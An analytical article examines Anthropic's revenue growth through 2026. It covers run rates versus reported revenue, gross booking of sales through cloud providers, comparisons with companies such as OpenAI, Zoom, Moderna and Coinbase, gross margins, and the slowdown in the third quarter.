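Amodei's remark in May 2026 about growing 80-fold in a year shows how easily people misread annualised growth. Fortune's headline for Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *Anthropic grew 80-fold in a single quarter*, presented a yearly pace as three months' growth. The article itself correctly includes the words "on an annualized basis" in its first sentence, and later gives the run rate as $30 billion, about three times its earlier level.

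The 80 almost certainly came from extrapolating one quarter's tripling to a full year. Revenue that triples four quarters in a row ends at 81 times its starting size (3 × 3 × 3 × 3). Anthropic's run rate was $9 billion at the end of 2025. Tripling would bring it to $27 billion by the end of March, which fits the more than $30 billion that the company announced in April.

Growing 80-fold in a single quarter would have taken Anthropic from a run rate of $9 billion to one of $720 billion, or from $2 billion of quarterly revenue to more than $160 billion. Amodei also wasn't predicting that the pace would last a year and, according to Deccan Herald, called it "too hard to handle".

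Reported revenue grew more slowly over the same three months. It rose 2.3-fold, from $2.04 billion to $4.73 billion, which annualises to about 29-fold.

The two measures differ because they compare different dates. The run rate compares the end of December with the end of March. Reported revenue compares the average of October to December with the average of January to March, which is in effect mid-November with mid-February. Anthropic's sales accelerated during the winter, and the high level they had reached by March counted for only one of the first quarter's three months. Much of that rise appeared in the next quarter's reported revenue, which grew 2.4-fold.

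Annualising then widens the difference. Over four quarters, quarterly growth of 2.3-fold compounds to 29-fold, while threefold growth compounds to 81-fold. Small errors grow in the same way. Using April's $30 billion as the figure for the end of March would raise the quarter's growth to 3.3-fold and the annualised figure to about 123-fold.

Annualising a single month's growth is riskier still. Anthropic's run rate rose 14%, from about $71 billion at the end of September 2026 to about $81 billion at the end of October, which annualises to nearly fivefold growth. Ehsan calculated the September figure, while NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B* attributes it to the company's disclosures. If the September figure was really $72 billion, just over 1% higher, annualised growth drops to about fourfold.

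### Which measure to use

Reported revenue measures how much a company earned over a completed period. The run rate measures how fast it was selling on a particular date, which should be given with the figure. Growth calculations should use the same measure at both ends. Comparing October 2025's $7 billion run rate with 2024's reported revenue of $386 million would make Anthropic look 18 times as large in under a year.

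Reported quarterly revenue is better for comparing companies when both have published it, because companies can calculate run rate differently. If one company has published only a run rate, it is reasonable to compare that with four times the other company's revenue for the nearest quarter, though this makes a fast-growing company look slightly smaller. Growth should be annualised only when the periods differ in length, and the result should appear with the original growth and the number of months.

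## Correcting for sales made through cloud providers

Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay Amazon, Google or Microsoft instead of Anthropic directly. These three companies rent out computing power and software over the internet, and they offer Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry, according to Sacra's company profile *Anthropic*. A bank that already runs its systems on Amazon's computers can add Claude to its existing account without signing up a new supplier. Amazon bills the bank, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*.

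Anthropic counts the bank's whole payment as revenue. Its quarterly revenue includes such payments in full, and the run rates Amodei quoted presumably did too. When Microsoft sells OpenAI's models, OpenAI counts only the part of the customer's payment that it receives.

### A $100 sale

Suppose the bank spends $100 on Claude through Amazon. Reuters calculated that the cloud providers kept about 16 cents of each dollar of such sales in 2025. At that rate, Amazon would keep $16 and Anthropic would get $84.

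Under gross booking, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and the $16 fee as a cost. Under net booking, it records $84 of revenue and no cost for the fee. If running Claude for the bank costs Anthropic another $50, its profit is $34 under either method, which is 34% of gross revenue or 40% of net revenue. Gross booking therefore makes a company look bigger but less profitable per dollar of sales.

### Principal or agent

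Under US accounting rules, the method a company must use depends on who controls the service before the customer receives it. The company in control is the principal and books the full price as revenue, while a company that only arranges the sale is an agent and books just its commission. A hotel reservation website, for example, usually doesn't control the rooms, so it counts only its commission as revenue. Two common signs of control are responsibility for delivering the service and freedom to set its price.

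If Amazon is an agent, Anthropic has sold the bank a $100 service and paid Amazon a $16 commission. If Amazon is the principal, Anthropic has in effect sold the service to Amazon for $84, and Amazon has resold it to the bank for $100.

According to Reuters, Anthropic says it is the principal because it sets the prices, delivers the service and contracts directly with the customers. At the end of 2025, the cloud providers were responsible for collecting 60% of the $909 million that customers owed Anthropic. But collecting a payment doesn't make a company the seller, just as processing a shop's card payments doesn't make a firm the seller of the shop's goods.

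Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI counts only its own share of sales through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, so a $100 sale adds about $20 to its revenue. Futurum Group explains that OpenAI treats Microsoft as the primary provider in these sales, while Anthropic treats its cloud partners as distribution channels. US accounting rules allow both treatments. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor quoted in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained*, said that even two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions, depending on their contracts and the case they make to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

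SEC staff can challenge a company's accounting policies before it lists its shares. Anthropic filed five confidential amendments before it published its prospectus, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1*, and it was still booking these sales gross at the end of that process. That is some reassurance, but Anthropic had to state on the front page of the prospectus that the SEC has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the document.

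### What the cloud providers keep

Anthropic counts the cloud providers' cut as a cost, under "sales, marketing, and partnerships". Reuters reports that this line includes the fees paid to channel partners, the outside companies that help sell Claude, and Hindustan Times confirms that the cloud providers are among them.

Haranas (2026) reports in *Anthropic Spends $2.7 Billion On Channel Partners Ahead Of IPO* that the cost line rose from $120 million in the first half of 2025 to $3.17 billion in the first half of 2026. Higher fees to channel partners made up $2.7 billion of the increase, and marketing and advertising another $273 million. Since the fees were at most $120 million in the first half of 2025, they must have been between $2.7 billion and $2.82 billion in the first half of 2026.

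| Period | Total revenue | Share sold through clouds | Sales through clouds | Channel fees | Fees as share of total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | 11% | about $5 million | | |
| 2024 | $386 million | 32% | about $124 million | about $10 million | 3% |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | 47% | $2.16 billion | about $351 million | 8% |
| Jan–Jun 2026 | $16.29 billion | 48% | about $7.8 billion | $2.7–2.8 billion | 17% |

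The shares for 2023 to 2025 cover Amazon and Google, while the 2026 share also includes Microsoft, which signed its deal with Anthropic in November 2025. The 2024 fees are Reuters' figure for 2025, $351 million, minus the $341 million increase that Anthropic gave.

The share of Anthropic's sales made through cloud providers more than quadrupled between 2023 and 2025 and then levelled off. The fees kept rising, from about 8 cents per dollar of cloud sales in 2024 to 16 cents in 2025 and 35 cents in the first half of 2026. The last figure probably somewhat overstates the cloud providers' own cut, since Anthropic has other channel partners. Even so, selling through the clouds appears to have become considerably more expensive. Anthropic warned in the prospectus that changes in its distribution terms could affect this cost.

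Anthropic also buys computing power from the same three companies, and those payments are in a separate cost line, which came to $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. The payments add to the cloud companies' revenue, not to Anthropic's, so they aren't a reason to reduce its sales figures. Critics of Anthropic's "circular deals" point out that Amazon and Google invest in the company and get money back when it pays for compute. Purchases of Claude by Anthropic's investors would be a better reason for concern, and Reuters notes that the cloud companies are also customers.

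### OpenAI's $8 billion

In an April 2026 memo to staff, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, called Anthropic's run rate "inflated", according to Axios' *OpenAI rips Anthropic, distances itself from Microsoft* (2026). Gizmodo reported her estimate that Anthropic was overstating its run rate, then around $30 billion, by about $8 billion. She objected to how Anthropic accounts for its revenue-sharing deals with Amazon and Google, and said OpenAI's own figures were closer to what it "would be held to as a public company". Morningstar's *OpenAI, Anthropic Highlight Revenue Gains as IPO Hype Builds* questioned whether OpenAI's figures met that standard either.

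Anthropic told Reuters in June that it follows established accounting practices and books the gross amount because it is the principal. Each company has a point, since the customer chose to spend $100 on Claude but Anthropic received only $84 of it.

However, Dresser's $8 billion figure for the overstatement looks too high. It is 27% of a $30 billion run rate, while channel fees were about 17% of revenue in the first half of 2026. At that rate, the overstatement would be about $5 billion. Deducting the entire cost line, including advertising, would raise it only to $5.8 billion.

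She may have deducted more than the resellers' cut. Anthropic's compute costs include the cost of serving customers who come through partner channels. Microsoft presumably pays to run the models before OpenAI gets its 20 cents on an Azure sale, so somebody at OpenAI could reasonably subtract Anthropic's equivalent costs before comparing the two companies.

A source familiar with Anthropic's finances gave Axios a much lower estimate, saying that net booking would reduce the company's revenue by 6% to 10%. That range fits 2025, when fees were 8% of revenue, but not the first half of 2026.

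Whether Anthropic or OpenAI had the larger run rate in the spring of 2026 could depend on how sales through cloud providers are counted. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts their combined run rate at about $55 billion at the end of March. If Anthropic had $30 billion of that, OpenAI had about $25 billion. Taking 17% off Anthropic's figure also leaves about $25 billion, making the two roughly equal. By Dresser's estimate, Anthropic was behind. According to the paper, the dates and amounts behind such figures are uncertain, so a difference of a billion or two means little.

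By the summer, Anthropic was ahead under any of these corrections. Its run rate was $65 billion, against more than $40 billion for OpenAI. Axios, using its source's estimate, put the corrected lead at roughly $19 billion to $21 billion. If fees are 17% of revenue, Anthropic's run rate falls to about $54 billion and its lead to about $14 billion. Even Dresser's 27% would leave Anthropic at about $48 billion.

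Comparing the companies on gross booking would instead mean raising OpenAI's revenue, possibly by a lot. If customers spent $5 billion a year on OpenAI's models through Azure (an invented figure), OpenAI would currently count about $1 billion of it, and gross booking would add the other $4 billion.

### The effect on growth

Growth is much less sensitive to the method, because Anthropic booked these sales gross at both the start and the end of the period. If fees always took the same share of revenue, gross and net revenue would grow at exactly the same rate. A difference appears only when that share changes:

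Net growth = gross growth × (1 − fee share at the end) / (1 − fee share at the start)

The fee share can rise because more sales go through cloud providers or because the providers keep more of each sale. If a company's gross sales grew tenfold while it moved all of them from its own website to resellers charging 20%, its revenue booked net of fees would grow eightfold.

Anthropic's fee share rose. The simplest correction is to deduct the whole sales, marketing and partnerships line from revenue in both periods. That line was 19% of revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 10% a year earlier, according to another Hindustan Times article. The revenue figures below come from Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*, with the 2025 amount taken to one more decimal place.

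| | Jan–Jun 2025 | Jan–Jun 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.163 billion | $16.29 billion | 14.0-fold |
| Sales, marketing and partnerships | $0.120 billion | $3.17 billion | |
| Revenue minus that cost | $1.043 billion | $13.12 billion | 12.6-fold |

This method deducts too much because it deducts advertising as well as fees, and advertising is unrelated to gross booking. But it does so in both years, so the growth figure isn't necessarily too low. Deducting only the fees gives 12.9-fold growth if they made up the entire $120 million in early 2025, and 11.7-fold if they were zero. They were certainly above zero, since Anthropic was already selling through Amazon and Google. Fees were about 62% of the cost line in all of 2025, and applying that percentage to the first half gives 12.4-fold growth.

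For calendar year 2025, the correction is smaller. Revenue grew 11.9-fold before fees and 11.3-fold after them. A stricter test is to exclude cloud sales entirely. Anthropic's remaining revenue grew more slowly than its cloud sales, but it still rose 9.2-fold, from about $262 million in 2024 to $2.43 billion in 2025.

Amodei's claim covered nine months of 2025, and the cloud providers' fees for that period can only be estimated. This estimate assumes that the providers handled 32% of sales at the start and 47% by October, as in the yearly figures, and kept 16 cents of each dollar of those sales throughout. His $1 billion then becomes $0.95 billion, his $7 billion becomes about $6.5 billion, and growth falls from sevenfold to 6.8-fold. If the providers had kept nothing at the start but 16 cents per dollar by October, growth would still be about 6.5-fold.

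## Choosing fair comparisons

Anthropic's revenue grew about sevenfold in the nine months behind Amodei's claim, and neither the accounts nor the cloud providers' fees change that figure much. Whether this was the fastest growth ever depends heavily on the size of the comparison companies when their growth began.

### Starting size

Anysphere, which makes the AI coding tool Cursor, is an example of how much faster a small company can grow than a large one in percentage terms. Mishra's *AI Startups Growing Faster Than OpenAI Competitors* puts it among the fastest-growing startups ever but gives no figures. According to press reports, its revenue run rate grew from about $1 million to about $100 million in roughly a year, by January 2025.

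OpenAI also grew faster when it was small than Anthropic did in 2025. It reportedly made $28 million in 2022, according to You and Bye, who write for the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *OpenAI’s revenue has been growing 3x a year since 2024* (2025) puts its run rate at $2 billion by the end of 2023. That is a 71-fold rise, which exaggerates the growth because the first figure is a year's revenue and the second is a run rate. Even a quarter of that rise would be about twice Anthropic's ninefold rise in 2025.

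Anthropic grew faster in 2024 than in 2025. VentureBeat gives its run rate as $87 million in January 2024 and $1 billion that December, a rise of more than 11-fold in 11 months. Anysphere grew at a similar rate from a similar size, going from about $100 million to over $1 billion in the ten months to November 2025.

Above a run rate of $1 billion, Anthropic has grown much faster than OpenAI did. Anthropic's run rate rose from $2 billion at the end of March 2025 to over $30 billion in early April 2026, about 15-fold in a year. OpenAI's was also $2 billion at the start of 2024 and reached about $5.5 billion a year later, an estimate made by subtracting Anthropic's $1 billion from Epoch AI's combined figure for the two companies. The claim therefore depends on the size condition Amodei attached in July 2025. A minimum starting size above $1 billion would favor Anthropic even more, while a much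 lower one would add Anysphere and OpenAI's early years to the comparison.

### Three tests

Growth from a common base is the measure closest to what Amodei probably meant. It compares how much companies' revenue multiplies in a year, starting from about $1 billion. We can also measure how long a company takes to grow from, say, $1 billion to $10 billion in revenue, or how many dollars of revenue it adds in a year, though that last measure favours companies that are already very large.

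Measuring how long a company took to grow from one revenue level to another can hide a sudden rise. Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth* notes that Nvidia, which makes the chips behind most AI systems, took eight years to go from $10 billion to $100 billion. But nearly all of that growth came in two years towards the end, when its revenue started at about $28 billion and slightly more than doubled each year.

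Comparisons across decades also need an adjustment for inflation. Axios' *Anthropic's unprecedented growth* (2026) calculated that Anthropic's gain in one quarter was nearly four times Google's gain over three years. Anthropic's run rate had risen by $21 billion, while Google's revenue rose from about $400 million in 2002 to $6 billion in 2005. In today's money, Google's gain is more than $9 billion, which lowers the ratio to a little over two.

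Inflation also affects the choice of starting year. US consumer prices rose by about 80% between 2002 and 2025, so a company with $560 million of revenue in 2002 was about as large as one with $1 billion in 2025. Google's fair starting year is therefore 2002, when it took in $440 million, rather than 2003, when it first passed $1 billion. The earlier start helps Google, because its revenue grew 3.3-fold in the year after 2002 and 2.2-fold in the year after 2003. Inflation within a single year is too small to change these multiples much.

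### The comparison

The table's revenue column is not adjusted for inflation, while the dollars-added column converts increases that predate 2024 into 2025 prices. For rows with reported revenue, the last column follows Epoch AI's method and counts the years from the last one below $1 billion to the first one above $10 billion. For rows with run rates, it counts months.

| Company | Measure | Period | Revenue | Growth | Dollars added | Under $1 billion to over $10 billion |
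|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Run rate | 2025 | $1 billion to $9 billion | 9-fold | $8 billion | about 13 months |
| Anthropic | Reported | 2025 | $0.39 billion to $4.59 billion | 11.9-fold | $4.2 billion | 2 years |
| Anthropic | Reported | Year to September 2026 | $2.74 billion to $35.3 billion | 12.9-fold | $32.5 billion | as above |
| OpenAI | Run rate | 2024 | $2 billion to about $5.5 billion | 2.8-fold | $3.5 billion | 17 to 28 months |
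| Anysphere | Run rate | January to November 2025 | $0.1 billion to $1 billion | 10-fold | $0.9 billion | not reached by then |
| Google | Reported | 2003 | $0.44 billion to $1.47 billion | 3.3-fold | $1.8 billion | 3 years |
| Salesforce | Reported | Year to January 2009 | $0.75 billion to $1.08 billion | 1.4-fold | $0.5 billion | 10 years |
| Facebook | Reported | 2010 | $0.78 billion to $1.97 billion | 2.5-fold | $1.8 billion | 5 years |
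| Zoom | Reported | Year to January 2021 | $0.62 billion to $2.65 billion | 4.3-fold | $2.5 billion | not reached |
| Coinbase | Reported | 2021 | $1.28 billion to $7.84 billion | 6.1-fold | $7.8 billion | not reached by 2025 |
| Moderna | Reported | 2021 | $0.80 billion to $18.5 billion | 23-fold | $21 billion | 1 year |
| Nvidia | Reported | Year to January 2025 | $60.9 billion to $130.5 billion | 2.1-fold | $70 billion | began the AI boom above $10 billion |

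None of the established software companies grew nearly as fast as Anthropic from a base near $1 billion. Zoom grew the fastest of them, in a year when the pandemic moved much of the world's office work onto video calls. Anthropic grew at least twice as fast as Zoom, measured by either run rate or reported revenue.

OpenAI sells the products most similar to Anthropic's. Its run rate passed $1 billion sometime in 2023 and, according to The Information, stood at $10 billion in May 2025. The exact date in 2023 matters little, because OpenAI took 17 months just to go from $2 billion to $10 billion, while Anthropic went from $1 billion to $10 billion in about 13. gu-log's *Epoch Data* (2026), a blog's account of an Epoch AI comparison, reports that after reaching $1 billion of annualised revenue, Anthropic grew about tenfold a year and OpenAI 3.4-fold.

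Some of this evidence was available before Amodei made the claim. In May 2025, when Anthropic's run rate reached $3 billion, Alex Clayton of the investment firm Meritech said he had studied the stock market listings of more than 200 software companies and never seen such growth. Mediafax's *Anthropic explodează* reports his remark and adds that the data company Snowflake took six quarters to grow from $1 billion to $2 billion, while Anthropic took one. Clayton's sample leaves out companies that never listed, including OpenAI.

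News coverage often counts years since a company's founding instead. Mediafax's *Anthropic raportează pentru prima dată venituri mai mari decât rivalul său OpenAI* says Google reached $30 billion a year after 13 years, Amazon after 16, and Anthropic after five. VentureBeat gives Salesforce about 20 years and Anthropic under three "from a standing start". The two figures for Anthropic differ because one count begins with its first sales and the other with its founding. Ekonomim's *Anthropic'ten dev sıçrama*, citing an analysis by Motley Fool, uses a threshold of $65 billion and gives Alphabet about 16 years and Meta about 15. These comparisons are much weaker evidence than growth from a common base, because they set Anthropic's run rate, or a quarter's revenue multiplied by four, against other companies' full-year revenue. They also ignore inflation, and they make any company that spent its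 early years on something it wasn't yet selling look slower.

### Moderna and Coinbase

Moderna grew faster than Anthropic, although Jim VandeHei of Axios found no match for Anthropic in any industry or era. Moderna began selling its Covid-19 vaccine at the end of 2020, and its revenue rose 23-fold in 2021 from about $800 million. VandeHei set aside companies that grew through government contracts, so he might exclude Moderna because governments bought most of its vaccine, but those sales were still real. Amodei's claim covers only software companies, so it excludes Moderna either way.

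Epoch AI looked for US companies in the past 50 years that grew from under $1 billion to over $10 billion in three years without relying on mergers. It found Moderna, Google, Uber and the natural gas exporter Cheniere Energy. The search relied largely on questions to AI chatbots, with spot checks by hand, so it could have missed some companies.

Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, is a more awkward case for Amodei. It didn't reach $10 billion, so Epoch AI's search would have missed it. During the crypto boom its revenue grew 7.1-fold in nine months, from $315 million in the third quarter of 2020 to $2.23 billion in the second quarter of 2021. Anthropic's reported revenue grew 7.0-fold over the nine months Amodei cited, from a lower base of $197 million a quarter. On this measure, Coinbase had already matched Anthropic by October 2025.

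Coinbase's customers use an app, but they pay it mostly commissions on trades, as they would pay a stockbroker. Most people would call it a financial company rather than a software company, and by that definition the October claim holds. September's wording, "the fastest-growing technology company in history", is harder to defend, since Coinbase has long called itself a technology company. The classification no longer matters, because Anthropic has since grown faster than Coinbase did, and from a larger base. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was 14.7 times what it had been a year earlier, while Coinbase's best comparable figure is about 12 times.

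At larger sizes, Anthropic's growth has no close rival in any industry. Among companies with more than $10 billion of revenue, Epoch AI found only three that had more than doubled it in a year: Nvidia (twice), Cheniere, and the drug maker Gilead Sciences, which went from $11 billion to $25 billion in 2014 because of a hepatitis C treatment. Anthropic's run rate passed $10 billion in January 2026 and reached $81 billion on 31 October, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). That is a roughly eightfold increase in under ten months.

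### Overtaking OpenAI

In August 2026, You and Bye concluded that Anthropic and OpenAI were both growing "about as fast as, or faster than any company of their size". Their conclusion is more cautious than Amodei's claim, and it covers two companies instead of one.

They attached a caveat to Anthropic's figures. Anthropic was catching up with a larger rival, so some of its growth came from taking a bigger share of the market, not from the market's own expansion. To remove that effect, they added the two companies' run rates together:

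| Date | Combined run rate | Anthropic's part | Anthropic's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | $6.5 billion | $1 billion | 15% |
| Start of 2026 | $30 billion | $9 billion | 30% |
| August 2026 | $105 billion | $65 billion | 62% |

The combined run rate was $2.1 billion at the start of 2024. It grew 3.1-fold that year and 4.6-fold in 2025, and You and Bye estimate its growth in 2026 at 7.5-fold a year.

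On these figures, Anthropic's ninefold growth in 2025 came from both a growing market and a larger share of it. The market grew 4.6-fold, so Anthropic would have grown that much if its share had stayed at 15%. But its share doubled, and 4.6 times 2 is roughly nine. This breakdown is approximate, partly because the two companies book cloud sales differently, which makes Anthropic's share look somewhat larger than it is.

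Winning customers from a competitor is still growth, so the caveat doesn't refute the claim, but that part of the growth has a ceiling. A company with 15% of a market can multiply its share more than sixfold, but once it has 62% it can't double it. The market's expansion was also extraordinary apart from one company overtaking the other. The two companies' combined revenue grew faster in 2025 than Zoom's did in its best year, and from a starting point about ten times as large.

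In 2025, OpenAI added more run rate in dollars than Anthropic did, about $15.5 billion compared with $8 billion. The OpenAI figure comes from subtracting Anthropic's run rate from the two companies' combined run rate. Anthropic led in 2026, adding $56 billion by August while OpenAI added about $19 billion.

### Is Anthropic a software company?

Anthropic's customers pay for access to programs that run on somebody else's computers, as Salesforce's customers do. This is a better reason to call Anthropic a software company than its industry code. Anthropic files under the code for prepackaged software, as do Microsoft and Salesforce, but companies with very different costs can share a code.

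One objection to comparing Anthropic with software companies is that its customers mostly pay by use. The Irish Times points out that 83% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from consumption, while traditional software companies depend on regular subscriptions. Sacra's figures put the share at 79% over the first nine months, which implies about 75% in the third quarter. An analyst interviewed by Morningstar said that outsiders can't tell whether this kind of revenue is durable and recurring. That is a good reason to distrust the run rate, but the objection is weak as an argument that Anthropic doesn't sell software, since Snowflake also charges mostly by use and is widely considered a software company.

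The cost of computing is a stronger objection. Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* reports that compute took 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, down from 251% in the first quarter of 2025. By Sacra's figures, the share rose again to 58% in the third quarter. It was much higher when Amodei made the claim. Over the first nine months of 2025, Anthropic spent $4.38 billion on compute and took in $2.55 billion, a ratio of $1.72 to each dollar of sales that few software companies have ever reached.

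Investors seemed unsure how to classify Anthropic. In May 2026, Tunguz wrote in *Anthropic grew from $1B to $30B in 15 months* that the company could become either "a high-margin software business or a capital-intensive utility". He estimated that investors valued Anthropic at 17 times its next year's revenue and the software company Palantir at 49 times, although he expected Anthropic to grow nearly three times as fast. He attributed the gap partly to how much money Anthropic needs to raise and partly to doubts about its profits.

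### Why the gross margin flatters Anthropic

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of supplying customers:

Gross margin = (revenue − cost of revenue) / revenue

Established software companies often have gross margins of 70% to 80%. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic had revenue of $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.38 billion on serving customers. That gives a gross margin of 85%, which is as good as almost any software company's and up from 12% a year earlier.

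But Anthropic books most of its compute spending outside the cost of revenue. The company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in those six months, and at least $5.93 billion of it went on training, research and internal use, which Anthropic books mainly as research and development. It treats its computers as one resource shared among all these purposes and does not disclose how it divides the cost, so outsiders can't check the division. Moving $1 billion of that cost from research to serving customers would lower the gross margin by six percentage points.

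OnlyCFO acknowledges in *The Anthropic S-1 Is Here!!!* that other software companies also book development as research. But a traditional software company can write a program once and sell it for years, while more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 came from models it had released in the previous six months. If customers keep moving to the newest model, Anthropic has to keep paying for new ones to maintain its current sales, and part of its research spending is a cost of supply.

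How large a part is a matter of judgement. OnlyCFO tried half, and called the choice arbitrary. That lowers the margin for the first half of 2026 to about 55.5%, from which we can also work out the result if all of it counted:

| Costs deducted from revenue, first half of 2026 | Share of revenue left |
|---|---|
| Serving customers | 85% |
| Serving customers, partner fees and marketing | 66% |
| Serving customers and half of research and development | 55.5% |
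| All compute and infrastructure | 45% |
| Serving customers and all research and development | about 26% |

The last row makes Anthropic look worse than it should, because some of the research is for models that will bring in revenue later, and Anthropic expects that revenue to be much larger. The first row makes the company look better than it should. PitchBook (2026) used compute data to estimate a second-quarter gross margin of about 44% before the prospectus was public, so even professional analysts can be far from the official figure when they don't know which costs a company will leave out.

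Anthropic resembled a software company even less in October 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* reports a gross margin of minus 94% for 2024, when Anthropic spent $1.94 on servers for every dollar it earned, and an expected margin of 50% for 2025.

"Software company" is still a fair label for comparing revenue growth, because it describes what customers are buying, but it is a poor guide to what Anthropic's profits will look like. Heavy spending on data centres doesn't determine whether the label fits, since Microsoft and Google now spend enormous sums on them too. Dropping the label would also affect the claim less than one might expect. It would add Coinbase and Moderna to the comparison of percentage growth and Nvidia to the comparison of dollar growth, but Anthropic's lead over Google, Facebook and Zoom would not change.

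### Which versions pass

In this table, "true" means that no known company contradicts the statement. Private companies that never published their sales could still do so.

| Version of the claim | October 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest percentage growth of any software company, whatever its size | False: OpenAI and Anysphere grew faster while small | False |
| Fastest percentage growth of any software company from about $1 billion | True, if Coinbase is a financial company | True |
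| Fastest percentage growth in any industry from about $1 billion | False: Moderna | False: Moderna |
| Fastest percentage growth in any industry from about $10 billion | Anthropic was still too small | True |
| Fastest software company from $1 billion to $10 billion | Too early, at a run rate of $7 billion | True |
| Most dollars added in a year by a software company | False: Microsoft and Alphabet | False: Microsoft and Alphabet |

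Measured by dollars of revenue added, the claim has come closer to being true. Microsoft's revenue rose by about $37 billion in the year to June 2025, nearly nine times as much as Anthropic's did in 2025. In the year to September 2026, Anthropic added $32.5 billion. If its fourth-quarter revenue only matches the third quarter's, it will add about $46 billion in calendar 2026. That would exceed Microsoft's gain but not the $75 billion that Alphabet, Google's parent company, added in 2021.

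## What drove the growth, and whether it lasted

Anthropic didn't expect to grow as fast as it did after Amodei's claim. In October 2025 it was aiming for a run rate of $20 billion by the end of 2026, or $26 billion at best, according to *Anthropic Aims to Nearly Triple Revenue in 2026* (Reuters, via Newsmax, 2025). It passed $30 billion in April 2026 and had reached $81 billion by the end of October, though most of the rise came before August.

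### Coding agents

Claude Code came out in the first quarter of 2025, when Anthropic's revenue was $376 million. By the second quarter of 2026, quarterly revenue was about 30 times as high.

Coding agents use far more tokens than chatbots, which answer a question once. An agent fixing a bug may edit and test the code many times, using tokens at each step. Once programmers trusted agents with their daily work, one programmer could cost an employer as much as a department of chatbot users. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 fits this explanation. Usage-based revenue rose by $24.2 billion from a year earlier and subscription revenue by $6.5 billion, according to Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026).

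The Irish Times attributes the surge in early 2026 to Claude Code and says AI companies are still looking for a comparable market outside programming. According to The Tribune, Anthropic explains its growth more broadly in its prospectus, crediting demand for its models, wider use by businesses, and products for complex tasks, including Claude Code and the office assistant Claude Cowork.

Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much of its revenue comes from coding. Claude Code made up about 18% of the run rate in February 2026, but coding's total share must be higher, because that figure leaves out other companies' coding tools, such as Cursor, which buy access to Claude by the token.

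### Existing customers

Net revenue retention is a group of customers' current spending as a percentage of what they spent a year earlier. Anthropic put its own at about 900% on 30 September 2026, meaning those customers were spending about nine times as much. In June, PitchBook had estimated 140%, with an upper bound of 170%.

Anthropic's revenue over the 12 months to September was 12.9 times that of the previous 12 months. If the 900% covers all customers over the same periods, customers from the year before supplied about 70% of the latest revenue (9 divided by 12.9), and newer customers supplied the rest. Financial Express reports that more than half of customers worth at least $100,000 a year used both Anthropic's developer platform and one of its applications in the third quarter, up from around 30% in late 2025.

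An average of this kind can hide large differences between customers. Suppose ten customers each spent $1 million last year, and one of them now spends $81 million while the other nine still spend $1 million each. The group's total has risen from $10 million to $90 million, so its net revenue retention is 900%, even though only one customer increased its spending.

Anthropic's real customer base is less lopsided than that, but five customers still supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. They averaged roughly $1.7 billion each, and none supplied more than 10%. Muppidi and Hirsch (2026) note in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* that Anthropic did not name them. But the number of customers worth at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to more than 11,900, so the growth extended well beyond the largest customers. Azhar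 (2026) judges in *Anthropic’s S-1 in charts* that customer concentration is not a major issue.

Most of the 900% growth had also happened by the second quarter of 2026, when Anthropic's quarterly revenue had already grown 8.4-fold from the third quarter of 2025. A customer that multiplied its spending in the spring and then stopped increasing it would still appear to be growing fast in September.

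### New models and more compute

More than 80% of third-quarter revenue came from models less than six months old. This shows that customers switch quickly, but they might have spent just as much on the old models. The timing of Anthropic's growth is better evidence that new models bring in extra money. Anthropic points out in the prospectus that its quarterly revenue growth rose from 48% to 132% after it launched a cheaper model in November 2025. But use of Claude Code was also growing quickly that winter, and its effect is hard to separate from the new model's because a better model makes a better coding agent.

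Anthropic also needed enough compute to serve everyone. Its compute and infrastructure costs for the first nine months of 2026 were $14.4 billion higher than a year earlier, a rise of 329%. Revenue rose much faster:

| | Jan–Sep 2025 | Jan–Sep 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $2.55 billion | $33.24 billion | 13.1-fold |
| Compute and infrastructure | $4.38 billion | about $18.8 billion | 4.3-fold |
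| Revenue per dollar of compute | $0.58 | $1.77 | 3.0-fold |

If revenue per dollar of compute had stayed at 58 cents, spending $18.8 billion would have brought in about $11 billion. The rest of the growth came from getting more revenue out of each dollar. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic says its improving models have made its technology faster and more efficient to develop and serve. Using a larger share of compute for paying customers would also raise revenue per dollar, because compute used for training doesn't bring in revenue immediately.

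### The third-quarter slowdown

Anthropic's revenue grew 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and 47% in the third. A large company could hardly sustain 144% growth, but Anthropic's growth also slowed in dollars. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that Anthropic added $6.8 billion of quarterly revenue in the second quarter and about $5.4 billion in the third, the first time on record that it had added less than in the quarter before.

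Henry Blodget, who became known as an analyst during the dotcom boom, estimated monthly growth at 88% in February and 4% in September. The table converts his figures and others to yearly rates by compounding.

| Period in 2026 | Measure | Growth | Annualised growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Blodget's monthly estimate | 88% | about 1,950-fold |
| April to June | Reported revenue | 144% | about 36-fold |
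| July to September | Reported revenue | 47% | 4.6-fold |
| September | Blodget's monthly estimate | 4% | 1.6-fold |
| October | Run rate | 14% | nearly fivefold |
| End of July to end of October | Run rate | 25% | 2.4-fold |

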